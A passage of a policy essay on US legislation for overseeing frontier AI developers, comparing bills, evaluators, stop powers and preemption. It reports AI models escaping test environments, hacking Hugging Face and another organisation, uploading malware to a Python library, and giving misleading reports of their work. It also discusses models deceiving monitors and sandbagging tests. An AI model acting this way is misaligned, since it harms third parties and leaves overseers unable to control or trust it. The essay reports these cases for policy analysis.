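These results are compatible with METR's. Human researchers can work much faster with AI that writes code and runs experiments, even if the AI can't carry out a project alone. But the AI Futures Project's forecast depends on AI doing the whole job, and Epoch's test suggests that the last part may be hard. Epoch compared the models with only one human invention, so we can't estimate from it how long that part will take. The misleading reports are also worrying because a company that handed its research to such a system could have trouble finding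 out what the system had done.

Later evidence may not settle the matter quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026, November update) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The incidents of 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the models' cyber skills. The blogger Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company found this out only after the hack. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Rep. George Whitesides' office describes a system that broke out of its test environment and compromised another organisation's live systems,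 but does not name the companies. No federal agency knew about the episode in advance.

Anthropic's models have also caused trouble. One uploaded malicious software to a public library that Python programmers use, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The test model that filed the visa applications did less damage because the State Department processed none of them.

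The incidents show that developers can already lose track of what their models are doing, even in tests they designed. They are weaker evidence that a catastrophe is close. Small accidents can be a reason for patience, because engineers and legislators learn from them before a larger one happens. But legislators learn only from the accidents they hear about, and OpenAI itself took months to notice the message board.

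Some members of Congress responded quickly. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing to add rules on containing models to the pending bill. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced a bill that would have CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research. Under its testing agreements, CAISI could also ask developers how much of that research happens without human review.

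### The pacing statement and the training delay

The Whitesides bill was a response to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the end of the month (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

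The signatories asked only for the ability to slow AI development later. They reasoned that the world may need more time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. This is a good argument for starting early, because those tools would be of little use if they were unfinished when an emergency came.

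Critics accused the signatories of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says all of these criticisms have merit, as does the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop on its own.

In November, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The purpose was to improve alignment (how reliably a model does what its developer intends) and the security of the model's weights, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. More than 100 technical employees would move off the teams that make models more capable. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment,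 to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable.

The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait through the period of fastest progress, it would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks.

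Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that the wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". The two estimates aren't independent, since both use the AI Futures Project's model, which had just failed badly to predict METR's findings. They also measure only the length of the delay, and six weeks of security work could be worth having even if dangerous models arrived no later.

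Others want a much bigger slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits of AI are so large. In an interview with Fortune (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler criticized an earlier slowdown at Anthropic on more practical grounds, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. A company can reverse a voluntary delay whenever it likes, so Congress can't rely on one.

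### When a law signed in 2027 would take effect

Suppose the president signs an oversight law on 1 July 2027 that gives the agency and the companies 18 months to prepare. The law would take effect on 1 January 2029. The table compares that date with the forecasts.

| Milestone | Forecast | Compared with January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Likely in 2027 | One to two years before the law |
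| Same milestone, Daniel Kokotajlo's August forecast | 50% before 2029 | Even odds of arriving before the law |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks (Lifland and colleagues) | 35–65% before 2028 | At least a year before the law, if it happens |
| General intelligence, experts' 25% date (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2039 | About 10 years after the law |
| General intelligence, superforecasters' median | 2047 | About 18 years after the law |
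| General intelligence, experts' median | 2050 | About 21 years after the law |

The last three rows assume that the milestone arrives before 2100.

If the AI Futures Project is right, a law on this timetable arrives too late. For the law to be in force by January 2028, the president would have had to sign it by July 2026. Even a 60-day waiting period would recover less than a quarter of the 18 months. If the panel's experts are right, the president could sign the same law in mid-2037 and it would still be in force by their 25 per cent date. Signing in mid-2027 matters most if the danger arrives between these dates, for example in the early 2030s. For anyone who takes the 2027 forecasts seriously, shortening the phase-in is more important than perfecting the bill.

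The table leaves out dangers that don't depend on either milestone. Mythos could already find software flaws on a large scale in April 2026, so a law in 2029 would be late for that risk under any forecast.

### Acting too early against acting too late

Suppose that in early 2027 Congress must choose between passing a law that takes effect at once and waiting three years to learn more. Let p be the probability that a dangerous capability arrives during those three years. If Congress acts and the capability doesn't arrive, the premature law causes a loss of 10 units through paperwork, delayed products and mistaken rules. If Congress waits and the capability does arrive, the average loss is 90 units. These numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works, and for simplicity there is no loss if the law is in effect when the capability arrives.

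- Expected cost of acting now: 10 × (1 − p)
- Expected cost of waiting: 90 × p

The two are equal when p = 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10 per cent. Above that, acting now is cheaper. The answer changes a great deal with the quality of the law:

| Assumption | Cost of acting too early | Loss the law prevents | Acting now is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| The law prevents only half the loss | 10 | 45 | 18% |
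| Congress can't get rid of bad rules | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Both problems at once | 60 | 45 | 57% |

Someone who gives the AI Futures Project a one-in-four chance of being right, and otherwise expects no danger before 2030, would have a p of about 12.5 per cent, because the middle of the group's range for AI that surpasses top experts is 50 per cent. That is enough to justify a good law now, but not one that is hard to repeal or only half as effective. A sceptic about short timelines can therefore still support early action, though even someone alarmed by them can reasonably oppose a bad bill.

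The method is unreliable when the possible loss is extreme. If waiting could lead to a loss of 10,000 units, acting now is better whenever p is above about 0.1 per cent, and the same reasoning would justify almost any rule against almost any imagined catastrophe. People who support a law because they think AI could kill everyone still need evidence that the danger is likely enough to take seriously and that the particular law would reduce it.

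### The risk of fixing the wrong rules in place

Opponents of quick legislation worry that Congress will write today's mistakes into law. Lawfare notes that many bills treat AI as a static, uniform technology, and that their definitions may not cover future models. The AI Futures Project's experience with forecasting supports this worry. It first based its predictions on the length of coding tasks that a model can complete. By August 2026 it had found what Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call "huge weaknesses" in that method and was using others. A statute based on the old measure would have been out of date within a year, and Congress rarely amends laws that fast.

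One reply is to add a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless Congress renews it. This limits the harm from a mistake, and it fits Collingridge's own advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. But Congress might renew a bad law out of habit, as critics say it has done with Section 702, a foreign surveillance power. It could also let a good law lapse during a budget fight.

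Congress could also tie the powers to what a model can do, so that stricter duties begin only when tests find a dangerous ability. If the panel is right about 2050, most of those duties would not apply for years and would cost little. This approach avoids guessing at a date or relying on training computation, but it depends on the tests. If METR is right that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, a model could gain a dangerous ability before anyone noticed.

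The third option is to pass emergency powers first and detailed standards later. A narrow power to halt a model that poses a serious and immediate danger needs no 18-month phase-in, so it could help even if the 2027 forecasts are right. Lifland expects "many huge problems" but still supports giving the government power to block releases and internal use, because the alternative is to trust the companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. An emergency power would work much better if developers also had to report test results and incidents from the start, because otherwise officials could halt a dangerous model only if its developer had chosen to tell them about it.

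## The forms that oversight of AI companies could take

Congress could use at least nine tools to oversee AI companies, and most bills combine several. They range from requiring a developer to publish its safety plan to limiting how fast its models may improve.

An early bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make developers submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Cato Institute, the draft runs to more than 250 pages and covers workforce programmes and cybersecurity as well as frontier AI. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives'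 *FRONTIER Act* (2026), based on the draft's frontier provisions.

Three stronger proposals followed in November and December. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline and then a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

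### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's written account of which dangers it tests for, which results would worry it and how it would respond. The July FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year from enactment to publish and start following one. "Large" means revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish the results of its risk assessments.

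A framework costs little to write, and officials can enforce it, since a developer that breaks its own framework could owe up to $1 million a day. But, as with the state laws, the developer still decides how much danger is acceptable. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue minimum requirements within 180 days. The bill lists the topics these requirements must cover but doesn't require them to set a level of safety. ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for standards that the government sets and can enforce.

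### Incident reporting

Under the July bill, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. If the incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident, and so does loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The June draft left deception out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large developers must also submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

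Officials would learn much more under these duties than they do now, but not about incidents the developer has yet to notice, as happened with Anthropic's false police tip. The bill also doesn't protect developers from lawsuits in return for honest reports, so their lawyers would still have a reason to interpret "reasonable belief" narrowly.

### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

Much of the FRONTIER Act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's proposed threshold uses the same figures.

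The threshold is high. An attack that shut down a group of hospitals, killed ten patients and cost $200 million would fall well below it. The July bill also counts only the harm from a single incident. If criminals used a model for 200 separate ransomware attacks that each did $10 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but none of the attacks would qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft didn't specify a single incident. That draft might therefore have covered these attacks.

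Officials wouldn't have to wait for 50 casualties, because the definition covers the risk of such harm. A high threshold is also reasonable for the power to stop a model, since it discourages officials from using that power over ordinary harms. But it is harder to defend limiting what evaluators examine to the same threshold, because a model that can help someone attack one hospital can probably help them attack fifty.

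### Independent evaluators

An outside evaluator can check whether a developer followed its safety plan, or whether the plan was adequate. The July FRONTIER Act requires both. Every large developer must hire an auditor each year to check compliance. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO judges whether the company's safeguards are adequate, and can see unredacted records and interview staff. At least every six months, it reports to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to judge whether that is enough.

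The Great American AI Act draft had a similar system under CAISI, with evaluations twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked for them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the draft would also have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years.

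An article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues for private evaluators because adequate tests don't exist yet. The best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A guaranteed market would bring in money and talent to develop better tests. But the lack of adequate tests is also a problem for a law that requires audits immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint calls for severe-risk evaluations, outside audits and a safety condition on government purchasing, all of which rely on methods that nobody has developed.

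The bigger worry is that under the FRONTIER Act the developer hires and pays its own evaluator, so a strict evaluator could lose the client. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The bill forbids developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the result, and it bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs and revoke the licence of one that approved unsafe models. But the bill doesn't forbid a developer to replace a strict IVO with a more lenient one. It would be safer if developers paid a fee to the Commerce Department and the department chose the evaluator.

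Under the bill, evaluators must also judge a model's safeguards acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. But a malware expert has no special knowledge of how much a model will help the economy, and a very useful model could pass despite being very dangerous. If an evaluator misjudges a model, victims of a resulting catastrophe can sue it only for wilful misconduct. That protection may be necessary to attract firms to the work, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

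### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three recent bills. The other two, FRONTIER and MONITOR, leave the testing to private organisations, although in September Schiff had favoured placing monitors inside the companies.

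A government evaluator doesn't need to keep the developer as a client and can hold a security clearance. But an evaluator who works with a company's engineers every day may start to share their assumptions or hope to get a job there. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the government test AI models itself. The Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. This would make it harder for a developer to hide a problem, but foreign spies could then try to steal the weights from the government as well as from the developer.

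### Corrective orders

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds a fault in an airliner, it can issue an airworthiness directive requiring airlines to make a specific repair by a deadline. The July FRONTIER Act has only a weak equivalent. An IVO recommends a repair and the developer must respond, but the bill sets no clear penalty for declining to make the repair. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", so regulation might later add a stronger power.

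The SAFE AI Act gives officials a firmer basis for demanding changes because models would have to meet safety standards that the government sets. An order to fix a model is still harder to write than an order to fix an aircraft. An engineer can replace a cracked part and inspect the new one, but training a model to refuse one kind of attack may leave a dozen others available. The training may also make the model less useful to people who defend networks. Officials would do better to specify the result they want, such as passing a particular test, and let the developer decide how to achieve it.

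### Emergency stop power

The July FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order can cover training and internal use as well as public release, and it can be limited to certain users or uses. A company that disobeys faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary can issue the order on a preliminary judgement, and until it is final, courts can hear only constitutional challenges to it. A mistaken order could therefore cost a developer a month and a half of sales.

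The bill would also limit the executive branch's power by making the Secretary's order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it arguably did with Mythos in June. Developers would gain a hearing, published reasons and eventually review by a judge. But if the Secretary refused to act, no other federal official could restrict the model because of that risk.

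Anthropic faced a similar complaint in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. That would conflict with Amodei's public support for an agency that can block such releases.

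A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, addresses whether a company could obey a stop order. It would require the top developers to build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security would give the orders after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Neither bill would make it possible to recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

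### Licensing and the aviation model

A stop power lets a developer release a model unless an official intervenes, whereas licensing bars the release until an official approves it. Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The FAA, Amodei's example, licenses aircraft designs in this way. A manufacturer first applies for a type certificate. The FAA and the company agree on which safety rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them. The company then does most of the tests and calculations, and the FAA reviews them and observes some of the tests. After approving the design, the agency still checks the factory. An AI regulator could work the same way. The developer would run most of the tests to an agreed plan, and officials would repeat the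 important ones.

Certification can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes then killed 346 people. AI would be harder to certify because it lacks the decades of accident reports that aviation engineers use to decide what to test for. Users also often discover what a model can do after its release, so a regulator would need to keep testing it.

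Licensing also delays safe models along with dangerous ones when the regulator has too few staff, such as ten evaluators for forty applications. Congress could set a deadline after which approval is automatic, but then a developer would gain from submitting a model when the agency was busiest and least likely to finish its review in time.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would ban developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the testing programme, but unlike a licensing system, it wouldn't require the model to pass. The Energy Department would use the results to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days. It would also have to propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive analysis, takes this as a sign that the senators are serious about the danger.

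### Limits on the growth of capabilities

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues write that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The other bills deal with models once they exist, whereas this power could slow their development. The Whitesides bill would only have CAISI monitor that development.

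Inputs are easier to measure than capabilities, but limiting them may not slow progress much. Suppose CAISI lets a developer triple its training computation each year. If the developer's engineers also learn to get three times as much out of each operation, the effect is the same as a ninefold increase in computation. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but CAISI would need a reliable way to measure them, and a company could hold back its model's performance on the test. A limit on American companies also would not slow foreign ones, which is the main reason to want an international agreement first.

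### Developer liability

Courts can hold a developer liable for harm even if no regulator has to approve its models. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model under test hacked another company, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, the victim could sue the developer for the damage. That risk would give developers a reason to build better test environments, even if no official had thought to require them.

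Liability seems less suited to cases where a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, because the criminal, not the developer, commits the harmful act. It also does little about damage too large for the developer to pay for. Liability is therefore useful in addition to testing, but a poor substitute for it.

### The bills compared

The table covers the bills in Congress. A dash marks a detail that Hashim and colleagues don't give.

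| Proposal | Threshold | Regulator | Who tests | Power to stop | Penalties | State laws | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Energy Department | No release without taking part in testing | At least $1 million a day | No preemption clause | Starts within 90 days, ends after 7 years |
| Great American AI Act draft | Heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | CAISI | Licensed private evaluators | Referral to the Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Three-year preemption | Main developer duties end after 3 years |
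| FRONTIER Act, July | Above 10^26 operations, with three tiers of developer | Commerce Under Secretary for AI Security | Licensed private evaluators | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying a stop order | Preempts rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Stop power at once, frameworks after 1 year |
| FRONTIER Act, November | — | New Commerce regulator | Private evaluators | Government can block dangerous models | — | Stronger state laws survive | — |
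| SAFE AI Act draft | — | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Civil penalties and liability | Stronger state laws survive | Stop power almost at once, most duties after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | — | New Commerce regulator | Private evaluators | No release without approval | — | Stronger state laws survive | — |

Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, but the July FRONTIER Act could take longer to produce its first full evaluation. If the president signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 December to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO received its licence three months later, the largest developers would have until late March 2029 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until September 2029. Most of the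 SAFE AI Act's duties would begin in January 2029 if it were signed on the same day.

### One dangerous model under four bills

In a hypothetical case, the law is fully in force and an evaluator finds that a model from one of the largest AI developers can help an unskilled person write working attacks on hospital software. The model is due for release in three weeks.

Under the **Hawley-Blumenthal bill**, the evaluator works for the Energy Department. The department gives the developer a formal report on the risk and can recommend ways to contain it. A developer that has taken part in the programme and handed over everything the department asked for can release the model on schedule. Officials might delay the release by asking for more material, because the bill doesn't define when a test is finished. Otherwise they can only warn the company and tell Congress.

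Under the **July FRONTIER Act**, the evaluator is an IVO, and what happens next depends largely on whether it considers the risk both catastrophic and imminent. If it doesn't, but decides that its earlier approval of the developer's safeguards no longer holds, it has seven days to tell the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer then has another 21 days to file its response with the government, along with the IVO's opinion of that response. The government could therefore receive the response 28 days after the discovery, a week after the planned release. In the meantime, the developer can release the model unless its own framework forbids it.

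If the IVO does find an imminent catastrophic risk, the process is much faster:

- **Day 0:** The IVO reaches its conclusion.
- **Day 3:** This is the deadline for referring the matter to the Commerce Secretary.
- **Day 5:** The Secretary serves a provisional order halting the release. The bill sets no deadline for this step, so the date is an assumption.
- **Day 15:** The developer's time to ask for a hearing runs out.
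- **Day 45:** The Secretary must have decided the case, if the developer asked on the last possible day.
- **Day 50:** The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it.

A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. In this example the Secretary has only five days between the last date for a decision and the expiry of the provisional order. If the provisional order expires first, the Secretary can't issue a final order, because that requires a provisional order in force, and can't issue another provisional order on the same facts. A developer with good lawyers could try to exploit this deadline.

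Under the **MONITOR Act**, a private evaluator also does the testing, but the developer needs the regulator's approval before it can release the model. The regulator can withhold approval without anyone having to show that a catastrophe is imminent, and any delay keeps the model off the market.

Under the **SAFE AI Act**, the government evaluator would probably have found the problem earlier, because testing comes before the company's own staff start using the model. The Commerce Secretary could block the release if the model seemed unacceptably dangerous. Early testing matters because a model can do damage, or a spy can steal it, while it is still inside the company.

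### Preemption

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law. Congress can therefore set minimum requirements for AI regulation and let states add stricter ones, or it can bar states from going beyond the federal requirements.

President Trump has pushed for a federal AI standard that states can't exceed. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A month later he signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order signalled that the administration would challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The White House recommended legislation in March 2026, but CSIS notes that states continued to pass AI laws. The administration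 also pressured individual states. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* reports that the White House was "categorically opposed" to a fairly modest transparency bill from a Utah Republican. Jung concludes that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan offered a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state regulation of AI development for three years while letting states regulate how people and businesses use AI. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI replied that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption of state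 laws would make it do more harm than good.

The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause targets laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. But the Act also dropped the three-year limit, so the preemption would have been permanent. It set no later start date for the preemption but would have given developers a year to publish their federal frameworks, so California could have lost the power to enforce its law months before the federal duties replaced it.

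State attorneys general could still have sued developers under the federal act, but if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have stopped until the federal one ended. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a similar rule in the June draft. An administration friendly to a developer could use such a rule to take over a strong state case and pursue it weakly.

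By December the position in Congress had changed. None of the three newer bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The July bill's sponsors still have a reasonable case for a single standard. Representative Scott Peters warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026). Developers can manage differences between state laws while the requirements are similar. For example, a developer that meets New York's ordinary deadline for incident reports also meets California's, which is longer. State licensing would be more disruptive, because a developer might have to pass several different tests before releasing one model nationwide. Congress could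 prevent this by reserving licensing for the federal government, while still letting states set stricter rules on reporting and audits.

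## The case for light rules or no new regulator

Two groups oppose a strong federal regulator. The Trump administration accepts some guardrails, but wants to negotiate them with the companies and replace the states' laws with one national standard. Scholars at several free-market think tanks go further and see no need for an AI regulator, because existing agencies and courts can deal with the harm AI does. These scholars also have reason to object to part of the administration's current approach, since officials who can hold back a model just by asking are regulating it without a statute.

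### The administration's position

In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He was also suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules, and said officials should check whether the rules would help the public or the company. The White House's AI Action Plan that July called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the administration's other main reason for wanting light rules is fear of losing ground to China.

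The best argument for this approach is that agreements are quick to change. The task force can ask six companies for a new kind of incident report and have an answer within weeks, while Congress might need years to amend a law. Forecasts from the past two years have held up poorly, so it is reasonable to want rules that officials can rewrite quickly.

Trump's own statements make the position less clear. At the UN in September, he promised not to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), and said the Justice Department would watch AI closely. By November he had also expressed openness to more guardrails, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good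 but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

News organisations disagree about what Trump said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist regulation" instead, as does CBS News, cited in Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026). The difference matters because a president who opposes globalist regulation could still sign an American law. "Globalist" is probably right, since Trump had rejected a "globalist scheme" for AI at the UN two months earlier. But in both versions he went on to oppose "anything to control and stifle" AI, so the speech gives supporters of a domestic regulator little hope.

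The administration is also willing to use licences when it sees a threat to national security. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule that, according to Business Standard, would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before exporting advanced AI chips to customers in those countries. This rule and the June restrictions on Anthropic's models make it doubtful that the administration's approach is light. The written rules are light, but officials keep a great deal of discretion, and developers can't look up in advance what would lead officials to use it.

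The argument for one national standard is stronger now than when the state laws mostly required paperwork. California legislators opened their new session in December with bills on self-improving AI and on independent oversight of frontier developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A developer can't train one model to satisfy conflicting state limits. But a national standard needs requirements of its own. If Congress replaced the state laws with whatever the companies had agreed to, it would remove the only binding duties that frontier developers now have.

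### Leaving harm to existing law

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Congress in May 2025 to pause new state laws on AI. He supports "permissionless innovation", the title of a 2014 Mercatus Center book. Under this principle, people should be free to try a new technology without asking anyone first, and the law should step in when they hurt somebody. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also wants the law to target harmful conduct rather than the technology itself.

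On this view, much existing law already applies to AI. Fraud is illegal even when a chatbot writes the email. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI in medical devices, and civil rights law covers a landlord who uses an algorithm to reject tenants. People hurt by a developer's carelessness can sue for negligence. Existing regulators also know their own fields, so a medical regulator should judge a diagnostic tool better than a general AI agency that has to understand hospitals, banks and power stations at once. Courts rule on harms that have already happened, so they don't have to guess, as a new agency would, at harms that may never occur.

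Existing agencies can compel some information from AI companies without an AI law, at least once an incident has become public. The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to an Axios report listed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Insurance normally helps when damage exceeds what a company can pay, and insurers charge careless customers more. But Anthropic told investors in November that an AI catastrophe could be too big for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. Nonprofits suing the company quote this statement from its share-sale documents in Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Companies list even remote risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.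 Still, if no insurer can price the worst outcomes, the threat of a lawsuit won't do much to prevent them.

### The Public Citizen lawsuit

A case filed in San Francisco on 12 November tests how far existing law can go. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The complaint describes the Hugging Face hack and other incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database.

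The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement;
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- using or releasing models that could cause a catastrophe;
- using or releasing models that break into outsiders' computers;
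- using or releasing models that could slip out of their developers' control.

The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that damage public health or interfere with people's use of property.

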